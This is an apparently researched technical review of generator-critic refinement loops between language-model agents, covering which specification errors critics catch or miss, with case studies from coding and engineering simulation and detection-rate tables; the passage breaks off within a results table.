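# Generator-critic refinement loops between language-model agents: which specification errors the critic catches and which it misses

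## How the loop works and what its critic can compare

In a generator-critic loop, one language-model agent, the generator, produces a piece of work and a second, the critic, checks it. They take turns until the critic approves the work or a set number of rounds has passed. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) running with its own instructions and input, often with tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Papers also call the critic a reviewer, validator, verifier, evaluator or grader. The work under review, called the artifact, can be a program, a plan, a research brief, the setup of an engineering simulation or a proof.

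Developers build these loops because a single pass goes wrong too often. In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that writes months of fictional company email for testing search systems. Even the best models made mistakes following the instructions, even after the team extensively reworded them, and the team came to see validation checks and refinement loops as essential to the pipeline. How much a loop helps depends on which mistakes its critic reports, which depends first on what the critic can compare.

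### The algorithm

Write $r$ for the request, the user's own words, and $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the successive drafts. A loop with a limit of $n$ rounds then runs like this:

1. The user submits the request $r$.
2. The generator $G$ writes a first draft, $a_0 = G(r)$.
3. The critic $C$ reads the request and the current draft and returns a verdict and feedback, $(v_t, f_t) = C(r, a_t)$.
4. If the verdict is an approval, the loop stops and delivers $a_t$.
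5. If the critic has now reviewed $n$ drafts, the loop stops anyway. It delivers the last draft or reports failure.
6. Otherwise the generator revises, $a_{t+1} = G(r, a_t, f_t)$, and the loop returns to step 3.

A round is one pass of drafting or revising followed by a review. The loop can end at step 4 or step 5, but an artifact that exits at step 5 has not been approved.

The critic's verdict determines whether the loop continues, but its feedback guides the next draft, so vague feedback makes a round less useful. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The scores differed much less when the task was to make programs faster (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8), presumably because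 "make it faster" already gives a programmer most of the information a comment would.

The developer chooses the inputs to $C$, and can replace the request with a specification derived from it, add test output, or provide only the draft.

### Neighbouring methods

The generator-critic loop most closely resembles self-critique, in which one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, often within a single conversation. In a generator-critic loop, a separate agent with its own instructions and context checks the answer, although both agents may run on the same underlying model. The distinction therefore depends on the set-up, and definitions vary. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) counts self-critique under a changed prompt as one variant of the generator-critic pattern, alongside critique by another model and critique that relies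 on a tool.

Rereading alone often fails to improve accuracy on problems with a definite answer. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied one step of Self-Refine to five sets of puzzles and competition problems. Average accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o. These are older models, though o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The worst case was the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepSeek-R1 changed 38% of its answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

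A test-and-repair loop runs until it passes an external check (a test suite, compiler, proof checker or fixed rule) whose result does not depend on a model's judgement. Huang and Zhou distinguish it from the generator-critic loop, which ends on a judgement of quality rather than a deterministic result. Real systems mix the two patterns. In the goal-based loop described in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, an evaluator model checks the user's stopping condition each time the working agent tries to finish, and Anthropic favours conditions that a machine can count, such as the number of tests passed.

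In best-of-many sampling, the model answers the same question several times, and a vote or a scoring rule selects one answer. The generator receives no comments and makes no revisions. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used ten samples and a vote as one of its baselines. Sampling is a fair baseline for any loop because a developer can always use the same number of model calls for fresh attempts. Wan and colleagues included it for that reason, citing earlier work in which sampling beat self-correction once the number of samples matched the number of correction steps.

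In debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and move towards a consensus, so each instance is both generator and critic. Huang and Zhou warn that pooling the answers without a structured protocol can amplify errors.

### Origin and present use

In 2023 Self-Refine had one model draft, comment and revise for up to four rounds, and Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. Scores in mathematics hardly moved, however, and ChatGPT's comment on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, used an actor, an evaluator and a third component that turned a bare failure signal into written advice for the next attempt. CRITIC let the model consult a search engine or a code interpreter before commenting. On questions that require combining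 facts from several Wikipedia articles, ChatGPT's share of exact answers rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with the search engine and to 33.1% without it. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, simulated a software company in which pairs of agents, such as a reviewer and a programmer, worked on a subtask until two edits in a row left the code unchanged or ten rounds had passed. MetaGPT, another role-playing software team from 2023, had its agents follow standard operating procedures modelled on human ones, according to *Shadows in the Code* (2025).

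Commercial products now use the same loop. Google added a critic to its coding agent, Jules, in August 2025. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, explain that the critic reads a proposed change and its description, then flags problems without fixing them. Jules revises the change, and the critic can keep flagging problems until it finds no more. They say it should catch, for example, a change that compiles but silently drops a required field, or one that passes every test but fails on inputs the tests do not cover.

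Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a more explicit version. The user supplies a task description and a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader can mark one by one, such as whether a spreadsheet has a price column with numeric values. The grader runs in a separate context window so that the working agent's choices do not influence it. It returns "satisfied" or "needs revision". A session that reaches the limit on rounds, three by default and twenty at most, gets a separate result. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, this loop raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop.

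### From intention to artifact

A user starts with an intention, which no agent sees, and puts it into words as a request. In many systems, an agent then rewrites the request as a specification, a written statement of requirements that the later agents work from. Finally, a generator produces the artifact, which may be a program, design or document.

*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026) presents a system that designs load-bearing structures by topology optimisation, a numerical method for deciding where in a given space to put material. One agent translates the user's description into a structured problem file containing the objective, constraints, supports and loads. A second agent checks that file before any other agent writes code. Many loops have no such file, so the critic has to infer the generator's interpretation of the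 request from the artifact alone.

A specification error is a mismatch anywhere along this chain. At the first link, the request fails to convey the intention because the user left something out, chose an ambiguous word or wrote the wrong thing. Qian and colleagues found that ChatDev's agents, when given only vague guidelines, built a very basic Snake game and sometimes put fixed placeholder data in an information system where a user would expect a database. At the second link, the agent that writes the specification drops, distorts or adds a requirement. At the last link, the artifact departs from the specification. Each link can fail independently, so a program can follow its specification exactly and still do something that nobody requested.

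Developers can place a critic after any step that produces text. In January 2026, Google added one to its coding agent, Jules, to check plans. According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), before Jules runs any code, a second agent reviews each plan that no human will approve, and this cut the rate of failed tasks by 9.5%. Google does not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many tasks still fail.

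Barry Boehm described verification as checking whether one is building the product right, and validation as checking whether one is building the right product. Verification compares an artifact with its specification, and both are documents, so an agent can do it. Validation compares the specification, or the finished product, with what the user needs. A critic can do part of this by checking the specification against the request, which can catch a misreading. It cannot tell from the request alone whether the request matches what the user intended, so somebody has to ask the user or let the user try the product.

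### What the critic can compare

A critic can report only mismatches within its input or between its input and its independent knowledge. If it has only one side of a comparison, it cannot detect a mismatch, no matter how capable the model is.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) varied what the reviewer could see. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed thirty artifacts (programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), after Song had put five errors into each. Each review took place in the full conversation that had produced the artifact, in a fresh session with the original prompt and the artifact, or in a fresh session with the artifact alone. A reviewer with only the artifact can notice that two dates in a tutorial contradict each other, or that a statement about a well-known tool is false. But it can't tell that a chapter the user wanted is missing, unless tutorials of that kind normally have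 one.

A critic that can see both sides of a comparison does not necessarily use both. Song's fresh-session reviewers reported 13% of the planted omissions with the prompt and 19% without it, though this difference was not tested for significance. What the critic can see limits what it can find, and the measured detection rates are below that limit.

Models sometimes approve faulty code because they lack context. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) sorted the cases in which a model had judged a faulty function correct. The second most common reason, at 32%, was that the function had to use specific objects from the surrounding code, but the judge's input did not show this. The study does not really count these cases as failures of the judge. Limited context also led to some wrong rejections, in which a judge objected to code elements whose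 definitions it could not see, even though they belonged to the standard Java library.

A critic's independent knowledge includes the rules of a programming language, physical laws, general facts and the customs of a trade. Tools can extend this knowledge. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) set up a grader for research briefs that fetches every cited web page and checks every quotation against it. Without the fetched page, a fluent misquotation would look the same as a real quotation. Independence matters because a critic can share the generator's mistakes. If a model has learned a wrong rule for how some library rounds numbers, and both generator and critic run on that model, the program and the critic's expectation will contain the same mistake, so the critic will approve the program. No amount of further review by the same critic is likely to expose this shared error.

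A rubric also gives the critic another text to compare. With one, Anthropic's grader can even detect a fault outside the artifact. If the rubric does not apply to the deliverables, for instance because it contradicts the task description, the evaluation ends in "failed" and the agent does not revise. The grader can detect this contradiction because its input includes both texts.

### Names for errors and for wrong verdicts

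An inconsistency is a pair of statements that cannot both hold, within one document or between two. In a typical case, the pipeline of Sutradhar and colleagues produced project descriptions that referred to events still in the project's future. An omission is something required that the artifact lacks. Omissions were the most common topic in ChatDev's code reviews, where methods the programmer had left unimplemented made up 34.85% of the discussion between reviewer and programmer.

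"Boundary error" has two largely unrelated senses. In code, it means wrong behaviour at the edge of an input range, such as a program that works for 49 and 51 but fails at 50. In simulation, it means a wrong support or load on the edge of the modelled body. An engineer who models a shelf bracket must state where the wall holds it and where the books press down, and a model with the wall on the wrong side gives a precise answer to a different problem. A tester finds the coding error by running the program at the edge value, but a simulation with the wrong support or load may run without any error or warning from the software.

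An invented requirement is a demand the critic makes that is not in the request. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs, read their unjustified rejections, and found that some rested on demands about latency, reset style or coding conventions that were not in the specification. For ordinary software, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, list two similar risks of model reviewers: inferring non-existent constraints and insisting on stylistic "best practices" that have no bearing on the requirement. Both probably come from the critic's independent knowledge, because a critic that compares code with good practice will find mismatches, including some that concern things nobody requested.

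The critic can still give two kinds of wrong verdict. It can approve a faulty artifact, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. Mahmud defines the two rates most usefully, as the share of faulty artifacts accepted and the share of correct artifacts rejected. Correctness is always judged against some reference, which can itself be wrong. All twelve reviewers failed on only one module in Mahmud's benchmark, and the benchmark's specification for that module conflicted with its reference solution.

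The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the errors present that the critic reports. A critic can reject a faulty program because of a defect that does not exist. This is neither a false acceptance nor a detection, and it leads the generator to repair the wrong thing.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are unreliable across this literature because their meanings depend on what each study treats as a positive. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so a false negative is correct code that was rejected. Mahmud treats buggy code as the positive class, so the same error is a false positive. The terms have further meanings in studies that count individual comments instead of verdicts, such as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), on reviews of scientific papers, and *SWR-Bench* (2025), on comments about proposed code changes.

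| Work | What a "false positive" is there | Plain name |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | a faulty program that the reviewer judges to meet the requirement | false acceptance |
| Shinn and colleagues | a wrong program that passes the tests the model wrote itself | false acceptance |
| *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* | a faulty function that the model judges correct | false acceptance |
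| Mahmud (by its choice of positive class) | a correct module that the reviewer judges buggy | false rejection |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | a clearly false complaint about a paper without planted errors | wrong comment |
| *SWR-Bench* | an invalid suggestion on a code change | wrong comment |
| Song | a comment that matches no planted error | unmatched comment, possibly a real error |

The denominators differ as well. Shinn and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 16.3% on one set of Python problems and 1.4% on another, meaning the share of wrong programs among those that passed all the tests. This rate does not show what share of all wrong programs passed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* divides false complaints by all complaints, so its rate can rise even when there are fewer false complaints. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints about machine-learning papers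 from 12 to 9, but it also cut total complaints from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

### A shipping charge

A toy case shows how much turns on the critic's view. A shop owner sends this request: orders over 50 euros ship free, others pay 5 euros, and members pay half. The generator returns:

```python
def shipping_charge(total, member):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0.00
    return 5.00
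```

The comparison is wrong only for an order of exactly 50 euros. Shipping should cost 5 euros because the order is not over 50, but the program charges nothing. Programmers call this a boundary error. Tests at 20, 49.99 and 80 euros would all pass for a customer who is not a member. The program also has an error of omission. It lacks the member rule, so a member with a 30-euro order pays 5 euros for shipping instead of 2.50.

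A critic with the request and the program in its input can see both faults. If it reports them, the next draft might read:

```python
def shipping_charge(total, member):
    if total > 50:
        return 0.00
    return 2.50 if member else 5.00
```

The critic approves the program, which is the right decision given the request. However, the request does not say whether the free-shipping threshold applies before or after discounts. Suppose a customer has 54 euros of goods in the basket and a voucher for 10% off, which brings the price to 48.60. If the threshold applies before the discount, shipping is free. If it applies after, a non-member pays 5 euros. The program does not settle this either, because the result depends on which amount the rest of the shop's software passes in as `total`. A careful critic can report the gap and suggest that someone ask the owner. It cannot report an error,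 because the request contains no statement on this point for the program to contradict. A critic that rejects the draft because thresholds "must" apply after discounts has invented a requirement, as has one that insists on an error message for negative totals.

Larger systems put a specification between the request and the program. The table shows which faults a critic could then find from each pair of documents. "Yes" means that the critic can see both things it would need to compare, whether or not a given critic would compare them.

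| Fault | Program only | Specification and program | Request and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification has "over 50", program has `>=` | no | yes | yes |
| Specification has "50 or more", program follows it | no | no | yes |
| Member rule in the specification, missing from the program | a hint: `member` is never used | yes | yes |
| Member rule missing from both | the same hint, if the parameter survives | the same hint | yes |
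| Request silent on discounts | no | no | the gap, but not the answer |
| Owner meant "50 or more" and wrote "over 50" | no | no | no |

In the second and fourth rows, the critic in the middle column does its job properly but approves a program that breaks the request, because the error is one step earlier, in the specification. Giving that critic the user's original words adds only a sentence or two of input and makes both errors visible.

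No critic in the table can check the last row. At 50 euros, the first draft's `>=` charged non-members what the owner had in mind, but a critic faithful to the request would have had it changed.

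## A working case: critics in engineering simulation

Topology optimisation is a method for working out where in a given space to put material, for example to make the stiffest bracket from half the available metal. A program divides the space into thousands of small cells, calculates how the part deforms under load, moves material to where it most improves the design, and repeats the last two steps until the layout stops changing.

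TopOptAgents, the system Park and Chung published for this task in May 2026, has three critics. One checks the problem file, another checks each run of the program, and the third checks the finished design.

### The pipeline

Six language-model agents handle a request, and they run on different models:

1. The Scientist (GPT-4o-mini) turns the request into the problem file. If the user left out a value, the Scientist fills it in from standard practice.
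2. The Validator (GPT-4.1-mini) checks whether the file agrees with the request, whether the supports and loads make sense, and whether anything is missing. It repairs what it can and sends the rest back to the Scientist.
3. The Planner (GPT-4.1-mini) breaks the programming job into single functions.
4. The Coder (GPT-5.1) writes a Python script, and an ordinary program runs it.
5. The Reviewer (GPT-4.1-mini) reads the script and its output. If the run failed, it tells the Coder what to change.
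6. The Critic (GPT-4o) checks the result against four criteria, in order of priority: the output files contain something, the problem matches the request, the optimisation converged, and the design is sound. If a criterion fails, the Critic picks the agent that should try again and writes an instruction for it.

The Validator, the Reviewer and the final Critic all act as critics in a generator-critic loop, but their inputs differ:

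| Agent | User's request | Problem file | Program | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Final Critic | yes | yes | yes | yes, including pictures of the design |

The Reviewer never receives the request, so it cannot detect a mistake that appears in both the problem file and the program. Its job is to get the program running. In one case the Coder called a function that does not exist in the finite-element library. The Reviewer read the error message and told the Coder to delete the line, and the next run succeeded. In another case the Reviewer's advice led to a new error instead of fixing the old one, and it took another revision to get a working program. The loop can recover from bad advice of this kind because a program that still crashes goes back for another revision.

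### Two misplaced loads

The clearest examples of the Validator at work come from an L-shaped beam, made by removing a square with sides of 0.6 from the upper right of a square with sides of 1.0. This leaves a vertical arm and a horizontal arm that is 0.4 high and ends at x = 1.0. The user wants the vertical arm fixed at the top and a downward load of 1 newton applied at the top corner of the horizontal arm's end, at x = 1.0, y = 0.4.

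In one run, the Scientist assigned the load to the "right" edge but gave its position as x = 0.6, spread over heights from 0.2 to 0.4. The Validator reported that the right edge is at x = 1.0 and that the load covered half of that edge, although a point load should cover only three to five elements. The Validator moved the load to x = 1.0, narrowed it to heights from 0.25 to 0.35, and passed the file on without going back to the Scientist.

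A check without access to the user's request could have produced the Validator's message, which compares two entries in the problem file, the label "right" and the coordinate 0.6. Park and Chung nevertheless present the error as a mismatch with the request. The repaired load is also still in the wrong place. The user wanted it at the top corner, at a height of 0.4, but the new range stops at 0.35. The repair kept the incorrect midpoint of the Scientist's range, 0.30.

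In another run the load was on the correct edge, at heights from 0.36875 to 0.43125. That range is centred on the corner, but its upper half lies above the arm, in the part of the square that the user had removed, where there is no material to carry a force. The Validator tried to repair the file, still found an error, and sent it back to the Scientist. The Validator's message already contained the answer, a range from 0.3375 to 0.4. The Scientist entered those numbers, and this time the load does reach the corner. Park and Chung nevertheless say that this fault needed the Scientist's reasoning, because either the load or the empty region could move.

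### Faults that reached the final Critic

Some faults passed both earlier loops. In one run, the user asked for a limit on material volume, but the problem file limited stress instead. The program ran and the optimisation converged. Only the final Critic reported that the constraint was wrong, and it sent the case back to the Scientist.

In a second run, the finished design had its load in the middle of the right edge instead of at the upper end, as the user had asked. The Critic was again the first to report the error. Park and Chung do not connect this run with the Validator's repair at x = 1.0, but that repair would leave a similar error.

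The Reviewer missed both faults because it had no request to compare with. The Validator's misses are harder to explain, because the wrong constraint was already in the problem file and the Validator had both the file and the request in its input. Checking the constraints against the request is also one of its assigned tasks. Park and Chung argue that such a failure is invisible to any check that does not compare the converged output with the request, but the Validator could have found this one by comparing the problem file with the request. The final Critic may have succeeded because it runs on a different model, because it also had a picture and a program to look at, or just because it was a second chance to catch the error.

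Only the final Critic receives the picture of the design. In one run the picture showed a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty cells, a well-known numerical artefact. The Critic traced it to a filter radius that was too small for the mesh and had it increased. In another run, large areas were grey, neither solid nor empty, and the Critic changed the schedule that pushes cells towards one or the other. Neither fault contradicts anything the user wrote. The Critic recognised them from its general knowledge of topology optimisation, and Park and Chung accept that it will do worse on defects rare in its training data.

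Even their example of a clean run contains a discrepancy. The user asks for a load at the bottom corner of a cantilever's right edge, but one line in the Planner's task list puts it at the midpoint of that edge. The Coder also works from the problem file, so the program may still have placed the load correctly. The Critic had both the request and the task list in its input, but it rated the problem formulation "good" and approved the design.

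### Ten trials per problem

Park and Chung compared TopOptAgents with a single pass by GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, on three problems, with ten trials each. A trial succeeded if the optimisation converged to a valid design that matched the problem. They chose the problems by how much similar code is publicly available. The first was a cantilever beam, the standard textbook case. The second was a well-known test beam with its load moved from the lower right corner to the middle of the right edge, a placement few published examples use. The third was an L-shaped beam, where the aim was to minimise stress. Few public programs do this, and the beam's sharp inner corner makes the calculation delicate.

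The single pass was enough for the cantilever. On the beam variant, TopOptAgents succeeded in all ten trials and GPT-5.4 Thinking in eight. On the L-shaped beam, TopOptAgents succeeded in eight trials and GPT-5.4 Thinking in one. TopOptAgents needed 2 to 12 retries on the L-shaped beam, compared with at most one on the other problems.

We can conclude very little from the beam variant, because the systems differed by only two trials. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur almost half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.47). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one on the L-shaped beam (p = 0.005), although eight successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 95%.

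Several parts of TopOptAgents besides the critics could explain its large gain on the L-shaped beam. The system runs its code and repairs it when it crashes. The Coder's prompt includes a skeleton program that solves a cantilever problem with the right libraries. When a request mentions stress, the system also adds notes from the research literature on handling stress problems, which lengthens the Scientist's prompt from roughly 740 tokens to 5,800. The L-shaped beam is the only one of the three test problems where the goal is to minimize stress, so the largest gain came on the problem with the most extra help.

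Retries also raise the success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (2 retries) and a 75% chance in thirteen (12 retries). The comparison is rough, since a retry in TopOptAgents may repeat only part of the work, and somebody would still have to pick out the good attempt. But GPT-5.4 Thinking with a dozen attempts and a way to run its code would have been a much stronger baseline.

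Park and Chung report no ablation, which would repeat the test with one component removed and could have separated these explanations. Their examples show that each critic can catch a real fault, but they don't report how much the Validator or the final Critic added to the success rate.

### Pipelines tested with and without a critic

Similar teams of agents have been common in simulation for some time. MechAgents, which Park and Chung cite as a predecessor, split elasticity problems among agents for planning, formulation, coding, execution and critique. Park, Moon and Ryu present MCP-SIM, a system for vague or incomplete prompts, in *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*. A few other groups have measured the effect of removing the critic.

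*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. Its agents set up fluid simulations in OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program. On 110 cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system succeeded 86% to 88% of the time with its reviewer and 45% to 57% without it, depending on the other settings. It averaged fewer than two review loops per case. An older OpenFOAM system, *MetaOpenFOAM* (2024), could not handle moderately complex tasks after its developers removed the reviewer, because nothing then triggered another attempt.

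In Foam-Agent's test, a case succeeds if the simulation runs. The reviewer diagnoses errors and proposes corrections, and without it a case that crashes is not retried. The ablation therefore measures the value of retrying after a failed run, not whether the reviewer can tell a right boundary condition from a wrong one.

Yue and colleagues also compare Foam-Agent with OpenFOAMGPT, another system for setting up OpenFOAM cases. OpenFOAMGPT's developers had not released their code, so the 37.3% figure reported for it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a variant of Foam-Agent without its reviewer. That figure is oddly lower than every no-reviewer result in the ablation with the same model, and it is not good evidence about OpenFOAMGPT itself.

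A simulation that runs can still be badly wrong. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the time step of a molecular simulation as an example. Suppose the user asks for 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 only wastes computing time. A step of 10 crashes the run, so any loop that executes the code will catch it. A step of 3 corrupts the results but the run completes normally, so someone has to read the script to notice the error.

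Boundary conditions can also be wrong without triggering an error. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) gives an example in which the user wanted one side of a body to lose heat to air at 20 kelvin. The model instead fixed the temperature of that side at 20 kelvin. The solver still converged, but temperatures near the boundary were off by about 80 kelvin.

Execution feedback alone can produce very large gains, so we should be careful about crediting critics with them. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on building models in Simulink, an engineering simulation tool. The agent's score fell from 78.46 to 7.88 when it could still build and compile models but not simulate them. The agent already did well on the ten tasks used, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random selection. But in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), six models wrote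 finite-element programs either in one pass or as agents that could execute and revise them. The gains from working as an agent varied by model and set-up, and some results got worse.

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of a critic. A constitutive model predicts the stress in a material from its deformation. A Creator agent writes one as a small neural network, and an Inspector agent reads the code and judges whether it meets nine physical conditions. For instance, an undeformed sample must store no energy, and rotating a sample as a whole must not change its energy. Both versions of the pipeline, with and without the Inspector, first check automatically that the code runs, trains and makes predictions, so comparing them isolates the Inspector's judgement much better than the Foam-Agent comparison does.

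Tacke and colleagues ran numerical tests on the models over many deformations to find out which ones obeyed the physics. With Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, the Inspector raised the share of delivered models that passed every test from 90% to 95%. With Kimi K2.5, an open language model, the share rose from 47% to 60%. Each percentage is based on about 120 models, so the improvement for Opus is roughly six models and could be chance. The critic seems to help, but by far less than the 30 to 40 points that Foam-Agent gained from its reviewer. Opus also rejected many valid models, which made up 97% of the rejected models that Tacke and colleagues tested.

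In a third version, the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself but was told to do so only when unsure. Kimi's share rose to 83%, while Opus's fell to 93%. Opus typically ran one or two tests, and it occasionally skipped the test that would have exposed a fault because it was confident the model met that condition. Kimi ran either all the tests or none. A pipeline that ran every test on every model would, by definition, deliver none that failed. Tacke and colleagues chose not to build it that way because they wanted to measure what the language models understood.

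### Fixed rules and model judgement

If a fixed rule can check something, there is little reason to ask a language model. Engineers who program industrial controllers have evidence for this. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites earlier work in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker together raised the success rate of model-written control code from 47% to 72%. (A model checker is a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of a stated property.)

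TopOptAgents' Validator combines a predefined function with a language model. The function checks that required values exist, the mesh cells have reasonable proportions, and the filter radius suits the mesh. The messages about the misplaced loads also seem to come from rules, since they give exact coordinates and element counts. The language model decides whether the objective, constraints and loads reflect what the user wrote.

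In the published examples, the Validator caught a load whose coordinate did not match its edge, a load that was too wide and a load on empty space. A program can detect all three errors from the problem file. The Validator missed a stress limit in place of a volume limit and "upper end" changed to "middle", which can be caught only by reading and understanding the request. These are a few cases that Park and Chung picked as illustrations, so they suggest where the Validator is weak but do not prove it.

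Rules also vary in how much they test. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes three checks that run before each structural analysis. The model must have nodes, at least one point must be fixed in at least one direction, and the loads must pass checks written for that type of structure. The second check will catch a frame with no supports, but not a shelf bracket attached to the wall on the wrong side, because that bracket has supports too. To write a rule that catches this error, someone would have to specify where the wall is in a form the program can read.

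Fixed rules can also replace some of a critic's judgements about images. TopOptAgents' Critic looks for grey areas in an image, which represent cells of intermediate density, but a few lines of code could compute the share of such cells. The review agent in *ChronoAgentic* (2026), a system that builds simulations of moving objects, receives both a description of the rendered video and the results of fixed physics checks on the recorded motion.

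Repairs need checking as much as first drafts do. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), which covers simulations that combine several kinds of physics, lists four recurring failures, one of which is corrections that damage working parts of the input. It uses these failures to argue for an explicit split between model reasoning and fixed code. Similarly, advice from TopOptAgents' Reviewer led to a new error. That error was noticed because it crashed the program, but a correction that moved a support would probably have gone unnoticed.

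WindPilot is the most developed example of such a split, and its logs record what each half found. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it to simulate wind around buildings and describe it in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*. Each task comes with a contract that lists what may vary between simulations, what must stay fixed and which files the agent must deliver. When the agent declares it has finished, fixed rules check its settings and files against the contract. A language model reviews the evidence only after these checks pass, and at most twice per task.

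The rules were good at exact comparisons. In one task the solver had recorded velocities at 52 points and 20 moments, but the agent delivered a table without the 20 moments. The rules compared the dimensions of the two tables and reported the difference, and the agent exported the data again. Over 30 tasks the rules found 101 distinct errors, 97 of which were gone by the last check. Most of the 101 errors were missing or unreadable files and numbers that did not match the raw data. The checks averaged about 21 seconds per task.

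The review found different kinds of problems than the rules did. In one task, which compared three simulations with different amounts of heating, the work had passed every rule when the reviewer reported that the heat flow at the ground, a boundary condition, did not match the contract. The agent corrected the boundary condition and reran all three simulations. A second review found that the delivered records still did not identify the actual solver runs, and that the registered processing script could not reproduce the reported numbers.

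Qu and colleagues scored each task out of 100, with 60 points for complete and traceable files and 40 for the numbers. The plain agent averaged 62.5. Giving it the contract in its prompt and an isolated workspace made no difference (62.3, on 28 of the 30 tasks). Adding the rules, the review and some time management raised the average to 70.5, and further consistency checks raised it to 72.5. The rules and the review were added in the same step, so their contributions cannot be separated.

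The reviewer also allowed submission in only 9 of its 57 reviews, so at least 21 of the 30 tasks ended without its approval. It demanded repairs in 34 reviews and found the evidence insufficient in the other 14. Qu and colleagues do not report how many of these objections were justified.

The final score on the heating task was 85 points, up from 60 for the plain agent. It included full marks for raw evidence and for numbers that a separate program could recompute. The missing 15 points equal the amount that the scoring scheme for comparable tasks awards for agreement with a reference solution, so the results apparently still did not match the reference after two reviews, a corrected boundary and three new simulations.

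## How often critics detect each kind of error

Logs from a working pipeline show which errors the critic caught, but not how many there were to catch. To measure a detection rate, researchers plant known errors in a piece of work and count how many the critic reports. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write comments pointing out bugs that people had inserted into programs written by ChatGPT. Most newer studies instead use general-purpose models with a review prompt as critics.

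### One error of each kind

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares detection rates for five kinds of error. The experiment reuses the thirty programs, tutorials and scripts from *Cross-Context Review*, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model then planted the five errors in each, one of each kind:

- a factual error, such as a wrong number, name or technical claim
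- an inconsistency between two parts of the artifact
- missing context handling, which causes trouble in a real environment
- a "recoverability gap", an odd label, since the matching question in the review prompt asks what a reader could misunderstand
- missing functionality, which is an omission in the plainest sense.

The artifacts contained 150 planted errors in total. Reviewers checked every artifact three times under each of ten conditions, for 900 sessions in all. The last of the five checks listed in the review prompt was whether anything was missing. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by line number and keywords. Song excluded 44 sessions because the call had failed or the records were doubtful.

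The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the reviewers reported. Claude saw only the artifact, and the other three models also saw the original request.

| Kind of error | Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Inconsistency | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Missing context handling | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
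| "Recoverability gap" | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest detection rate for every kind of error, but it reported only about 1.9 of the five errors in an average session. The reviewers found between a third and a little over half of the factual errors and inconsistencies, which involve wrong text. The other three kinds seem mostly to involve something missing from the text, and no reviewer found more than 34% of any one kind.

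Each row is based on only 30 different errors, and Song did not test the differences for significance. The range from 14% to 21% for missing functionality is a difference of about two errors. The gap in detection rates between factual errors and missing functionality is much larger and appears for all four reviewers.

### Fresh sessions, second passes and other models

The same experiment compared ways of choosing the reviewer. In the table below, the third column shows the detection rate over all five kinds of error, and the last column shows the share of the reviewer's comments that matched a planted error.

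| Reviewer | Input | Errors reported | Comments that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | conversation and artifact | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in that conversation | conversation and artifact | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | request and artifact | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | artifact | 27.1% | 31.5% |
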